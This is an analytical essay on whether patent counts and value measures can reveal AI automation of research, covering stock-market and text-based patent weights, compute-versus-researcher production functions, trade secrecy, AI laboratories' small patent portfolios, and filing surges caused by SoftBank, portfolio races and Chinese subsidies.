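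A patent's value to its owner can come at other companies' expense. Kogan and co-authors found that when innovation in an industry rose by one standard deviation, companies that did not keep up grew 2.7 to 5.1% less over five years. The total value of all companies' patents includes the winners' gains but not those losses.

### Renewals

Owners of US patents must pay fees 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after the grant to keep them in force. A rational owner pays only if the patent's expected future value exceeds the fee, so an analyst can give more weight to patents that last longer. A simple method weights each patent by the share of the maximum term that its owner paid for. Economists can also use the fees to estimate how patent values are distributed.

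Owners must pay to renew their patents, and renewals can be used to study private companies as well as listed ones. But a patent worth slightly more than the last fee falls in the same group as one worth a billion dollars, and Arora and colleagues note that renewals cannot provide detailed values for individual patents. A rich company may also renew almost everything because reviewing each patent would cost more than the fees, while a struggling start-up may abandon a good patent. The final renewal decision comes more than a decade after the grant, so renewals cannot show what AI did for inventors in 2026.

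### Text unlike the past and like the future

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compare the wording of patents. They consider a patent important if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones:

**importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents**

The similarity measure gives more weight to words that were rare in earlier patents, so a patent that introduces a term still gets credit after the term becomes common. Suppose a patent has an average similarity of 0.10 to patents from the previous five years and 0.25 to those from the next five. Its score is the second number divided by the first, or 2.5, while a routine patent might score about 1. The patents with the highest scores count as breakthroughs.

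This method does not depend on examiners' citations or share prices, so Kelly and colleagues could apply it to patents going back to 1840. Its weakness is that new vocabulary can look like new technology. If language models give patents a distinctive style, an early AI-drafted application will differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, so it could score as a breakthrough regardless of the invention it describes.

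Newer language models compare the meaning of whole passages. *A Text-Embedding-based Approach to Measure Patent-to-Patent Technological Similarity* (2020) uses this approach to score novelty and impact separately, and argues that it is less sensitive to the jargon of particular fields. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics*, tested several models against people's judgements of which patents were similar, and found that the best language models did much better than traditional word counts. Language models would probably also handle changes in terminology better, but no version of this weight can be calculated until later patents are available.

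### Inventor-level ratios

Patents name their inventors, so an analyst can also look for signs of automation in how individual inventors work. The table shows what one might expect if AI took over a growing share of research.

| Measure | Expected effect of automation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted patents per inventor | Rises | More equipment or computing per person |
| Inventors per patent | Falls if AI replaces specialists, rises if projects add AI experts | Lawyers become stricter or looser about whom they name |
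| Time between an inventor's filings | Falls | Faster drafting, or several filings on one invention |
| Technical fields per inventor | Rises | Two people with the same name counted as one |

The predictions about teams and fields are based on trends seen without AI. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Benjamin Jones, which found that teams get larger, and inventors older at their first invention, as knowledge accumulates. The usual explanation is that each person can master only part of a growing field. If AI supplies the missing expertise, a chemist might not need a statistician as a co-inventor, and might move into a neighbouring field without years of retraining. Acharya and colleagues' findings for AI adopters went against these predictions, though years without patents may have distorted the results.

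Small choices in the calculation can change these ratios. If ten inventors go from filing one patent each alone to filing ten patents in total as pairs, each name appears on two patents instead of one, so a count of appearances doubles while the number of patents stays the same. Dividing the credit for each patent among its inventors avoids this. Counts of fields also need to be corrected for the number of patents, because someone with ten patents will usually cover more fields than someone with two. The time between filings can be measured only for people who have filed at least twice, so it leaves out newcomers.

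A harder problem is that patents name only the people who helped conceive the invention. Suppose a laboratory employs 20 researchers and obtains 16 patents a year. Eight researchers conceive the inventions and the other 12 test them, so there are 2 patents per named inventor and 0.8 per researcher. If AI and robots then replace ten of the testers and the laboratory still obtains 16 patents a year, patents per researcher double to 1.6. Patents per named inventor stay at 2, so the patent record shows no change.

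Now suppose AI does half of the conceiving. The company might name only four inventors, in which case patents per inventor would double. But it might also name everyone who wrote a prompt or chose between the model's suggestions, because it needs human inventors for the patents to be valid. The ratio would then stay the same or fall. Changes in legal advice could therefore change the ratio as much as changes in how the research is done.

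A simple headcount also ignores differences in inventors' skill. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, faced the same problem with machine-learning researchers. They trained a neural network on 49,251 papers to predict citations and journal quality from the researchers' track records, and had it summarize each team's ability as a single number. This number explained more than 55% of the variation in those outcomes, roughly four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations. A similar score for inventors would help show whether a company had become more productive or had just hired better people, but it would still leave out AI's contribution.

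### Research productivity in growth economics

Economists who study long-run growth usually define research productivity without using patents. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use this definition:

**research productivity = growth rate of ideas / effective number of researchers**

Bloom and colleagues measure the growth of ideas by its results, such as growth in economy-wide productivity or crop yields. They generally estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so money spent on equipment also counts as effort. In their best-known example, the computer chip, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of their study as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. They found similar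 declines in many industries and companies.

Fort and co-authors dispute the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. They linked patents to confidential Census Bureau records on US companies from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D had risen. Companies also seem to get more from additional research than they used to. A 10% increase in a company's R&D was associated with 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by the mid-2010s.

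The two studies measure different things. Suppose a field has 100 ideas and its researchers add 5 a year, so ideas grow by 5%. Once the field has 200 ideas, the same researchers adding 5 a year produce only 2.5% growth. Patents per researcher have not changed, but research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it has halved. A rise in patents per dollar therefore doesn't refute their finding unless patents rise fast enough to keep up with the growing stock of ideas.

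More filing could also explain some of the rise in patents per dollar. Fort and colleagues have a good reply to this. If companies were filing more and more worthless patents, the link between a company's patents and its growth in sales per worker should have weakened over the period, but it did not. They suggest that other factors have held back growth, possibly including companies benefiting less from each other's ideas. Their patent data end before ChatGPT could have had any effect, so the data provide a baseline for studying AI's impact rather than evidence about it.

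The result also depends on which companies are included. Among listed companies, patents per R&D dollar fell, but citations and breakthrough patents per dollar rose. Listed companies' share of patents dropped from 63% to 55%. Stock-market weights exist only for listed companies, so an analyst who relies on them could miss a growing part of US invention.

### Computing power in place of researchers

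Patents per researcher can rise because each researcher has more computing power, even if AI takes over none of their thinking. Economists separate the two inputs with an idea production function, an equation that relates new ideas to the resources used to produce them. Besiroglu and co-authors use this one:

**new ideas per year = B × A^θ × S^γ × C^β**

*A* is the existing stock of ideas, *S* is the skill-adjusted number of scientists, *C* is computing capital and *B* is a constant. The exponents measure how strongly each input affects the production of new ideas. If β is 0.15, for example, 1% more computing capital produces about 0.15% more ideas a year.

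They estimated the exponents from 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. Instead of patents, they measured progress by improvements in accuracy on two standard tests, ImageNet and MS COCO. Across both tests, β was 0.145 to 0.176 and γ was 0.278 to 0.298. Doubling the computing power would therefore speed up progress by 11 to 13%, and doubling the number of scientists would speed it up by 21 to 23%.

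The same exponents imply that a laboratory that lost half its scientists would need roughly three to four times as much computing to keep up the same rate of progress. If it kept all its scientists and increased computing tenfold, ideas per scientist would rise by 40 to 50%. Someone looking only at inventors' names could easily mistake that increase for automation.

Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a company doing this kind of research should spend 29 to 44% of its budget on computing. In most areas of US academic science and engineering, capital equipment takes less than 20%. The researchers predict that work in other fields would speed up if it came to depend on computing in the same way, because companies can accumulate computers much faster than a country can train scientists. In their model, US productivity growth would rise to between 2.1 and 2.4% a year, compared with an average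 of 1.2% from 1948 to 2021. This assumes that the rest of science can use computing as effectively as computer vision did, but computer vision had unusually plentiful data.

The computers in these data were training and testing models that people had designed. An AI system that designs the experiments itself is a different kind of input, so older data can't show how well it would replace a scientist. The main uncertainty is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. Besiroglu and co-authors estimate that it is close to 1 for computing and scientists.

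*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity for AI companies and gets opposite answers from two analyses. It is 2.58 when the study counts all research computing, which suggests that AI researchers could keep making progress without many more chips. When the study instead counts how many experiments a company can run at the scale of the latest models, it is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case, a million extra AI researchers would achieve very little without more computing for their experiments.

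*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which better AI can replace human researchers. AI can become more efficient, so that each chip does more research, or more capable, so that fewer tasks require people. In the paper's model, tasks are complements, so the tasks AI cannot do limit the gains from doing more of the others. Efficiency improvements alone would therefore bring smaller and smaller benefits. Patents per inventor could rise in either case, so the ratio cannot show how close AI is to doing the remaining tasks.

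### When patents rise 30% and their value rises 5%

Suppose a large listed company introduces AI tools and raises its spending on computing from $100 million to $300 million a year, while its other research costs stay at $900 million. The values below come from the stock-market method and are adjusted for inflation.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named inventors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
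| Patents | 400 | 520 | +30% |
| Patents per inventor | 0.40 | 0.52 | +30% |
| Total value of patents | $4.0 billion | $4.2 billion | +5% |
| Average value per patent | $10.0 million | $8.1 million | −19% |
| Research spending | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion | +20% |
| Patent value per research dollar | $4.00 | $3.50 | −12.5% |

The company could accurately report that its inventors have become 30% more productive. But if the first 400 patents are worth as much as before, the other 120 add only $200 million, or about $1.7 million each, a sixth of the earlier average.

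One explanation is that the company now files on ideas it used to ignore, or splits each invention into more patents. If the total value tracks real invention, inventors produced 5% more and the company filed about 24% more patents per unit of invention (1.30 / 1.05 ≈ 1.24). Another explanation is that AI produced 120 additional minor inventions. That would still be automation, since people once had to make minor improvements themselves, but it would be weak evidence that AI could make major discoveries.

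A 5% rise in the company's share price that year could also explain the whole 5% increase in patent value, regardless of any change in invention. A company this size probably receives patents nearly every Tuesday, so the method would give it about the same total value for 400 patents as for 520. An analyst should therefore check other weights before deciding that the extra patents are poor. If they attract as many citations as similar patents from other companies, and their text scores are just as high, the stock-market method has probably missed a real increase in invention.

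Even a real 5% gain would be disappointing after such a large investment. With Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents, tripling computing power should by itself raise output by 17 to 21%. This company's research may depend less on computing than computer vision does, or its staff may still be learning to use the tools. Either way, each inventor produces slightly more than before, but the company gets less for each dollar it spends on research.

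## Inventions that never reach the patent office

Suppose the battery company from earlier discovers a new electrolyte and a better way of baking it. A rival can buy one of the company's batteries and analyse the electrolyte, so the company will probably patent it. The baking schedule leaves no trace in the finished battery, and a patent would reveal it to rivals, so the company will probably keep it secret. Patent records would then show one invention instead of two.

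### Patent, secret, publication or speed

Trade secret law protects valuable information for as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. It only helps against people who steal or leak the information, so a rival who works it out independently can use it freely.

A company can also publish its idea, which gives up control of it but stops anyone else from patenting it. Researchers also like working for companies that let them publish. In the United States, inventors can still file for a patent within 12 months of their own publication, but in Europe publishing first usually rules out a patent. Other companies try to sell the product first and rely on their lead. Many combine these methods, for example by keeping a drug secret until they file for a patent.

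Economists summarize the choice with the *patent premium*, which Arora, Ceccagnoli and Cohen (2008), in *R&D and the patent premium*, treat as the value that patenting adds to an innovation. In a simplified version, an invention is worth *v* without a patent, a patent multiplies that value by *p* after allowing for what rivals learn from it, and obtaining the patent costs *c*:

**file if (p − 1) × v > c**

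If an invention is worth $1 million and a patent would add 5%, the gain is $50,000, so the company should file only if the patent costs less than that. If patenting would reduce the invention's value, because the disclosure helps rivals more than the patent hinders them, the company should not file even for free. Using survey data on US manufacturers, the 2008 study found that patenting raised an invention's value on average in only a few industries.

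### What companies told surveys

The best-known survey on this subject is the 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey of 1,478 industrial research laboratories in the United States. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh reported the results in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). They asked managers what share of their innovations each form of protection had effectively protected.

| Average share of innovations protected effectively | Patents | Secrecy | Being first |
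|---|---|---|---|
| New products, all manufacturing | 35% | 51% | 53% |
| New products, drugs | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| New processes, all manufacturing | 23% | 51% | 38% |

Patents were least effective at protecting processes, which companies can hide inside a factory. The reason managers gave most often for not patenting an invention was that rivals could legally invent around the patent.

Anthony Arundel and Isabelle Kabla surveyed large European companies for *What percentage of innovations are patented?* (1998). On average, weighted by sales, the companies applied for patents on 36% of new products and 25% of new processes. For products, the share ranged from 8% in textiles to 79% in drugs. Edwin Mansfield had found higher rates in the United States in *Patents and Innovation* (1986), with more than 80% in drugs and about 60% even in industries such as motor vehicles. But he asked only about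 patentable inventions, while the European survey asked about all innovations. A count of patents misses both the inventions that companies choose not to patent and those that can't be patented.

The Berkeley Patent Survey of 2008 covered software start-ups, which the Carnegie Mellon and European surveys did not. About two-thirds of the roughly 700 software start-ups that replied had no patents and were not seeking any, while about three-quarters of biotechnology start-ups had patents or had applied for them. These are shares of companies, so a start-up with one patent and 50 unpatented inventions counts as a patenting company. The share of software inventions that reach a patent office is therefore probably well below a third.

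These surveys are old, and none included a company like OpenAI. Their results still suggest where to expect the largest gaps in patent records, because an AI company's most valuable discoveries are mostly software and mostly processes.

### What the AI laboratories file

IFI CLAIMS attributes 35 patent filings worldwide in 2025 to OpenAI, 8 to Anthropic, and none to DeepSeek or xAI. The four companies together account for about one in 5,000 of the AI applications it counted that year. Samsung filed the most, with 2,162.

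| Company | US AI applications, 2025 (IFI CLAIMS) | Generative AI patent families, 2014–2025 (WIPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 671 | 1,083 |
| Microsoft | 585 | 865 |
| Nvidia | 401 | 497 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 filings |
| Anthropic | 7 | not given |
| xAI | 0 | not given |
| DeepSeek | 0 | not given |

IFI CLAIMS gives 35 as the number of patents OpenAI filed in 2025, while WIPO gives 35 as the total OpenAI held in late 2025. They cannot both be right, because OpenAI already had nine granted US patents in August 2024, according to IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024).

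PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), an analysis by a patent-services company, lists 49 filings that OpenAI had made itself and that were public by July 2026. Their document numbers show that at least 17 were published before 2025, so OpenAI filed at most 32 of them in 2025. Unless the list is incomplete, 35 is too high for a single year and is more likely WIPO's running total. IFI CLAIMS also compares its 35 with the "fewer than five" OpenAI patents it had found about two years earlier, which seems to be a comparison of totals. If so, the 27 US applications in the table are probably also a total, and OpenAI's yearly rate is even lower.

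PatentVest's headline figure of 69 patent families includes 16 that OpenAI acquired with the chip start-up Rain and 4 that it acquired with the database company Rockset. A patent family usually groups applications for the same invention, but PatentVest lists some of these applications separately. For example, one system for operating a computer through a transparent overlay appears three times, as two US applications and one international one. PatentVest puts the number of distinct inventions at 34 to 36.

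Anthropic's totals vary even more. PatentVest finds about 17 families. Anthropic originally filed only about one of these and bought nearly all the others, the oldest from IBM. Lumenci, another patent-services company, lists 60 acquired patents. Counting individual patents instead of families could explain much of that difference. IFI CLAIMS's eight filings are harder to reconcile with a single family that Anthropic filed itself, though some may be new applications that continue families it bought.

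On any of these counts, an analyst could learn almost nothing about AI R&D automation from the patents, even though AI already does a growing share of Anthropic's research. If Anthropic's filings rose from 8 to 12 next year, the analyst could not distinguish the increase from chance. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, its core business plan. He also reads it as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

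Google, Microsoft and Nvidia file far more patent applications. They sell a wide range of hardware and software and have spent decades defending it against patent suits, so they have large legal departments and routines for filing. Their higher filing rate doesn't necessarily mean that their research is more automated. Companies can also patent the science of AI if they choose to. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google patented it. Other companies, including OpenAI, then built products on transformers.

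### Patents on products, filed at launch

OpenAI's patents mostly cover things that customers can see, such as the way ChatGPT edits text inside a document and a system that automatically discounts repeated prompts. WIPO also finds that OpenAI patents product features more than basic model designs, and concludes that the company still relies mainly on secrecy and speed.

The dates fit this explanation. According to PatentVest, OpenAI filed for a patent on its Canvas writing tool three days before launching it, and four patents on video generation have a priority date of 14 February 2024, the day before OpenAI announced its video model Sora. OpenAI must have built much of Sora earlier. The priority date seems to reflect when the company was about to make the invention public, not when its engineers made it.

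PatentVest goes too far when it concludes that OpenAI has no patents on training recipes. Its own list has a category for training, scaling and safety with six filings. Another OpenAI patent covers a way to train a computer-using agent from videos:

1. People label a small set of videos with the mouse clicks and key presses that produced each change on the screen.
2. A first model learns from these to guess the actions, using both earlier and later frames.
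3. That model labels a much larger collection of internet videos.
4. A second model trains on the newly labelled videos and learns to choose actions from earlier frames alone.

In April 2023, OpenAI applied to patent a method that closely matches one it had published in June 2022 for teaching a model to play Minecraft. The filing therefore revealed little that was still secret, and it came within the 12 months that US law allows after publication. Disclosing a training method it has never published would harm OpenAI much more.

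### Patents for defence

OpenAI also has a patent pledge, *Our approach to patents* (2025), which reads "We pledge to only use our patents defensively". The page is dated February 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) dates the pledge to 11 October 2024.

The pledge does not protect anyone who makes a patent claim against OpenAI, helps someone else make one, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". In *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), the law firm MBHB considers these exceptions very broad. A competitor that takes customers from OpenAI arguably harms it. Courts also have little experience with such pledges. The legal article *OpenAI's patent pledge* describes a UK High Court ruling on Moderna's patents as the first judicial analysis of how to interpret and enforce one.

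A company that wants patents mainly for defence needs enough of them to threaten a countersuit, and it matters little who made the inventions. It can buy old patents, as Anthropic did, or share patents with other companies. In April 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech set up a common pool of foundational AI patents to reduce legal disputes (Scherer, 2026, *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*).

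Lawsuits may push the laboratories to file more. In July 2026, the licensing arm of the University of Tennessee sued Anthropic over two neural-network patents (Ritti, *US lawsuit against Anthropic highlights hidden value in aging AI patents*, 2026). If Anthropic responded by filing 200 applications a year, its count would rise 25-fold because of a legal threat. Some companies may continue to do without patents. Iacurci of IFI CLAIMS told Axios that AI companies' approaches range from a robust portfolio to "a few defensive patents" or more reliance on trade secrets (*Patents for AI agents accelerate*, 2026).

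### Mathematics, algorithms and training recipes

Some discoveries never reach the patent office because the law excludes them. US courts do not allow patents on laws of nature, natural phenomena or abstract ideas, and they generally treat mathematics as an abstract idea. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such". An applicant with a new algorithm therefore has to claim a technical use of it, such as controlling a machine or making a computer run faster.

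AI has recently made many discoveries that can't be patented. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It is hard to think of a clearer example of AI doing intellectual work that people had failed to do, but nobody can patent a theorem. A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026), about 20 times the total number of patent filings WIPO counted for OpenAI.

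Algorithms are a less clear case. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-found method for linear programming, the mathematics of dividing limited resources among competing uses, such as assigning aircraft to routes. Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that the method solved one of the two big open problems in optimization. The number of arithmetic steps it needs does not grow with the number of digits in the data. In 1988, AT&T obtained a US patent on an earlier breakthrough in linear programming, Narendra Karmarkar's algorithm, by claiming its use in allocating resources. US courts have since become stricter about such claims. OpenAI could still apply for a patent until November 2027, but it would cover a particular use and would not record that AI had solved a famous open problem.

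The law often allows patents on training recipes. In 2025, a USPTO panel overturned an eligibility rejection of a DeepMind application on training a model to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Enforcing such patents is harder than getting them. Suppose a laboratory discovers that showing a model its training data in a certain order cuts the cost of training by 20%, and patents the method. A rival can read the patent and use the method in its own data centre. Customers see only the finished model, which may look the same whichever order the rival used. The laboratory could demand the rival's records in a lawsuit, but it would first need a reason to suspect infringement.

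A laboratory that patented a new training method would disclose a valuable technique to its rivals in exchange for a right it could seldom enforce, so *p* in the earlier formula is probably below 1 for such a method. This is a particular problem for forecasters because better training methods are among the main products of AI R&D automation.

### How AI could change the share of inventions filed

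If companies always applied for patents on 30% of their inventions, the trend in patents would still match the trend in invention. But AI could change that share, and there are good arguments for both an increase and a decrease.

AI could make patents less attractive by shortening the lives of products. A company that replaces its model every few months may abandon an invention long before the patent office grants the patent. Companies can pay for faster examination, and IPKat found that some OpenAI patents took only nine or ten months. But even a quickly granted 20-year patent is worth little if customers stop wanting the invention after a year.

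Disclosure may also become riskier. A rival could give a patent's description to an AI system and ask for alternatives that fall outside the claims. Inventing around patents was already the main complaint in the Carnegie Mellon survey, when people had to do it without AI. *The Patent Disclosure Trap* (Quinn, 2026) warns that AI could weaken the economic basis of drug discovery while helping to find new medicines. A drug company can't keep its molecule secret, because regulators and patients need to know what is in the medicine, but it could delay filing or disclose fewer of the related molecules it has tested.

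On the other hand, AI may weaken secrecy even more than it weakens patents. If a rival's AI system can work out from a sample how a product was made, a secret loses much of its value. Competitors who use the same AI models may also reach the same idea within months of each other. A company that keeps an invention secret risks having someone else patent it first, so it has a reason to file quickly, or to publish so that nobody can patent it.

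Cheaper filing also raises the propensity to patent, but only where *p* is above 1, as it may be for many minor inventions. Companies won't file on a training recipe with a *p* below 1, however cheap filing becomes. Falling costs could therefore fill the patent record with minor product features while the most important discoveries in AI research stay secret.

No survey has measured which of these forces is stronger, and the answer probably differs by industry. Drug companies have less room than software companies to file on a larger share of their inventions. If drug companies already file on 80%, filing on all of them would raise applications by only a quarter. If software companies file on 10%, a rise to 30% would triple their applications with no increase in inventions. In either industry, a fall in that share could hide real growth in invention.

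### Fields that patents could cover

Patents are most likely to show the effects of AI where competitors can inspect the invention, the law allows it to be patented, and the product sells for long enough to justify the cost of a patent.

| Field | What patents could show | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | New molecules and their medical uses | Failed candidates and screening methods |
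| Materials | New compositions, such as alloys and electrolytes | Recipes for making them cheaply |
| Chips | Circuits, packaging and manufacturing equipment | Factory settings that raise the yield |
| Machinery | Mechanisms that buyers can take apart | Improvements to the maker's own production line |
| Software | Visible product features | Internal tools and most algorithms |
| AI research | Some designs and training methods, often after publication | Unpublished training recipes and experimental know-how |
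| Mathematics | Technical uses of a result | The result itself |

Patent records cover drugs best, because companies file on most of their drug inventions and a new molecule is usually easy to define in a claim. Chips matter more to AI progress, but patents cover them less completely. An engineer who uses AI to design a better circuit can patent it, and the design is hard to keep secret because competitors can examine the finished chip under a microscope. If she uses AI to find oven temperatures that reduce the number of faulty chips, her employer has good reason to keep them secret, even if they increase the supply of computing power more than the new circuit does.

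## Filing surges caused by company strategy, subsidies and law

Patent counts can also change even if engineers invent no more or less than before, because a chairman wants a bigger portfolio, a city government pays for applications, or a court narrows what companies can patent. These causes affect different applicants, places and dates, so an analyst can often work out which one caused a surge.

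### SoftBank's filing drive

SoftBank Group, a Japanese technology investor, has more generative AI patent families than any other company. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* counts 2,985, and SoftBank filed nearly all of them in 2023. When these filings became public in 2025, SoftBank overtook Tencent (2,702), Ping An (2,240) and Baidu (1,902), according to IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling*.

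SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, took part in the drive himself. He told shareholders in June 2023 that he had come up with 630 inventions in about eight months, most of them about superhuman AI (transcript in SoftBank Group, *第43回定時株主総会*, 2023). He thought the majority were duds. He said five patent firms were working in parallel on his ideas alone, and his office ran three shifts so that he could photograph a page of his notebook before dawn and get a reply within five minutes. He also argued with OpenAI's GPT about one difficult idea for more than ten rounds, until it responded that the idea was feasible.

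At that pace Son would have produced just under 1,000 inventions a year, too few to account for all the filings. SoftBank had also asked its employees for ways to use generative AI, with a top prize of ¥10 million, and received 52,000 ideas in ten days. Filing on one in 17 of those ideas would have produced about 3,000 applications, but Son did not say whether the company filed on any of the ideas.

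A later student contest shows more clearly how a company can turn suggestions into patent applications. Under SoftBank's 2025 rules, students give up their rights when they enter, and SoftBank Group decides whether to file. The company may add its own examples to strengthen the patent, and the student does not check the text. If SoftBank later licenses or sells the patent, the student gets a third of the profit. The contest came too late to explain the 2023 filings, but it required very little research by SoftBank's own engineers.

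More than 3,500 of SoftBank's AI patent applications were published in April 2025 alone, according to *AI-Related Inventions in Japan* (2025), a presentation from the Japan Patent Attorneys Association. They covered telecoms, self-driving cars, energy, healthcare and the metaverse. Many followed the same formula: a system automatically identifies a problem and generates a solution. A company can apply that formula to one industry after another and file each version separately.

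The drive is easiest to see in a single technology class. Patent Integration's *5L010 管理・経営技術 Patent Trends* counts Japanese applications on management and business technology:

| Filing year | All applicants | SoftBank Group |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,696 | 5 |
| 2023 | 2,573 | 411 |
| 2024 | 8,265 | 5,977 |

Applications in the class more than tripled in 2024, but those from applicants other than SoftBank rose by only about 6%. SoftBank averaged 16 applications a day, including weekends. Its roughly thousandfold increase over two years is too large to be explained by more inventive engineers, so nearly all of it must come from a decision to collect ideas and file applications on them.

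WIPO dates SoftBank's filings to 2023, while Patent Integration dates most of them to 2024. Both are probably right, because WIPO seems to use the priority date and Patent Integration the date of the full application. Applications published in April 2025 would have a priority date around October 2023, even if SoftBank filed them in full in 2024. An analyst who mixed the two kinds of date could count one surge as two.

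A single major company can reshape a country's innovation statistics within a short period, according to WIPO's *Key takeaways and what comes next*. Total patent applications in Japan rose from 300,133 in 2023 to 306,855 in 2024, according to the Japan Patent Office's *特許行政年次報告書2025年版* (2025). SoftBank's increase in the business class alone equals about four-fifths of that rise, although earlier versions of the same applications may already be in the 2023 total.

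SoftBank's filing surge may not yet be fully visible in Japan's AI figures. The Japan Patent Office's *Recent Trends in AI-related Inventions* (2026) counts about 11,400 AI-related applications in 2023. Applications on core AI techniques stayed flat at about 2,400, but business applications rose notably, which the office attributes to rapid progress in generative AI. SoftBank's jump from 5 to 411 filings in one business class may explain part of that rise. The survey stops at 2023, so a future edition could show a much larger increase that looks like a national boom.

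### What SoftBank's applications are worth

Examination could help show how many of SoftBank's ideas deserve patents, but it will take time. The Japan Patent Office examines an application only if someone asks it to within three years. The official fee for filing is ¥14,000, while examination costs ¥138,000 plus ¥4,000 for each claim, so a company can file and put off the larger fee. By the end of 2024, the office had received examination requests for 75.8% of applications filed in 2021 across all applicants, but only 38.7% of those filed in 2023. SoftBank has until 2027 to request examination of the applications it filed in 2024.

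Some of SoftBank's applications may never need examination, because even an abandoned application can block rivals' patents on the same idea once it is public. In *소프트뱅크의 특허 폭탄* (2026), a column for ZDNet Korea, the patent specialist Park Byung-wook guesses that SoftBank filed many of them to block rivals in this way. He also thinks SoftBank must intend to make money from its portfolio through licences, sales or lawsuits.

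SoftBank would have to pay for examination only if it wanted enforceable patents. Park's second explanation becomes more likely if the company requests examination for 80% of the applications, and his first becomes more likely if it lets most of them lapse. The number of published families would be the same in both cases.

### Portfolio races

A company may also file more because its rivals do. Semiconductor makers are the classic example. A single chip can use hundreds of patented techniques belonging to many companies, and a factory costs too much to leave idle. A chipmaker that receives an infringement claim is therefore in a weak position unless it can threaten a countersuit. The two companies usually settle by licensing their portfolios to each other, and the one with the weaker portfolio may have to pay the difference in value.

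Suppose two chipmakers each have 500 patents, and neither pays the other royalties. One files for patents on 200 minor ideas it would once have ignored, hoping to collect royalties at the next negotiation. The other does the same to avoid paying. Their combined total rises by 40%, but neither has gained an advantage or invented anything it would not have invented anyway.

Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis found evidence of such a race in *The Patent Paradox Revisited* (2001). They interviewed people in the industry and studied 95 US semiconductor companies from 1979 to 1995. Managers said in surveys that patents did little to protect their profits from new chips, yet patents per dollar of research roughly doubled in the decade after 1982.

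Congress created a specialist patent appeals court in 1982, which strengthened patent owners' rights. Polaroid then won a case that forced Kodak out of instant photography, and Texas Instruments began to collect large royalties from other chipmakers. Hall and Ziedonis found that companies with a lot of money tied up in factories increased their filings most in response. These companies had the most to lose from a court order to stop production, so the pattern fits a race to accumulate patents better than a general improvement in research. Stronger patents also helped specialist chip designers enter the industry, and some of their patents probably reflect additional invention.

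The 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey suggests that strategic motives for patenting are common. Among laboratories that had applied for product patents, 82% said they did so partly to block other companies' patents, and 47% said they wanted patents to use in negotiations. Blocking matters even in industries without complex products. A drug company, for example, may patent molecules similar to its own so that nobody can sell a close substitute.

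AI companies have similar reasons to race. They have spent heavily on data centres, and one product can combine chips, training methods, search and a user interface. Park advises companies to start negotiating licences before a rival's portfolio becomes overwhelming, because waiting will weaken their bargaining position. He also recommends concentrating on high-quality patents instead of matching rivals' numbers. If companies follow only his first recommendation, SoftBank's drive could lead other companies to file more.

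A portfolio race is harder to identify than one company's filing drive, because many rivals file more at the same time, as they would if AI had made all their engineers more productive. Patents per research dollar rise in both cases. Hall and Ziedonis's comparison offers a way to distinguish them. A race is the likelier explanation if companies with expensive data centres or factories increase their filing much more than companies that use the same AI tools but own little equipment.

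### Chinese subsidies and targets

China receives more AI patent applications than any other country. The Japan Patent Office counts applications on core AI techniques, a category that excludes most uses of AI in other fields. These applications rose 83-fold in China, from 1,226 in 2014 to 101,459 in 2023, and sevenfold in the United States, from 2,733 to 19,336. Chinese applicants filed 91.3% of the applications in China over that period.

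Financial incentives drove part of China's wider patent boom. Shanghai began to subsidise patent applications in 1999, and most provinces soon followed. Some local governments reimbursed the official fees, and others paid a bonus on top, so an applicant could profit from a worthless patent. Patents also helped companies qualify as "high-tech enterprises", which pay corporate tax at 15% instead of 25%. Universities considered patent counts when promoting staff, and officials had patent targets to meet.

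*Patent Statistics* (Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi, 2015) estimated that subsidies had increased Chinese patent counts by more than 30%. It also found that patents were still related to companies' research spending and financial results, so the inflated counts remained somewhat informative.

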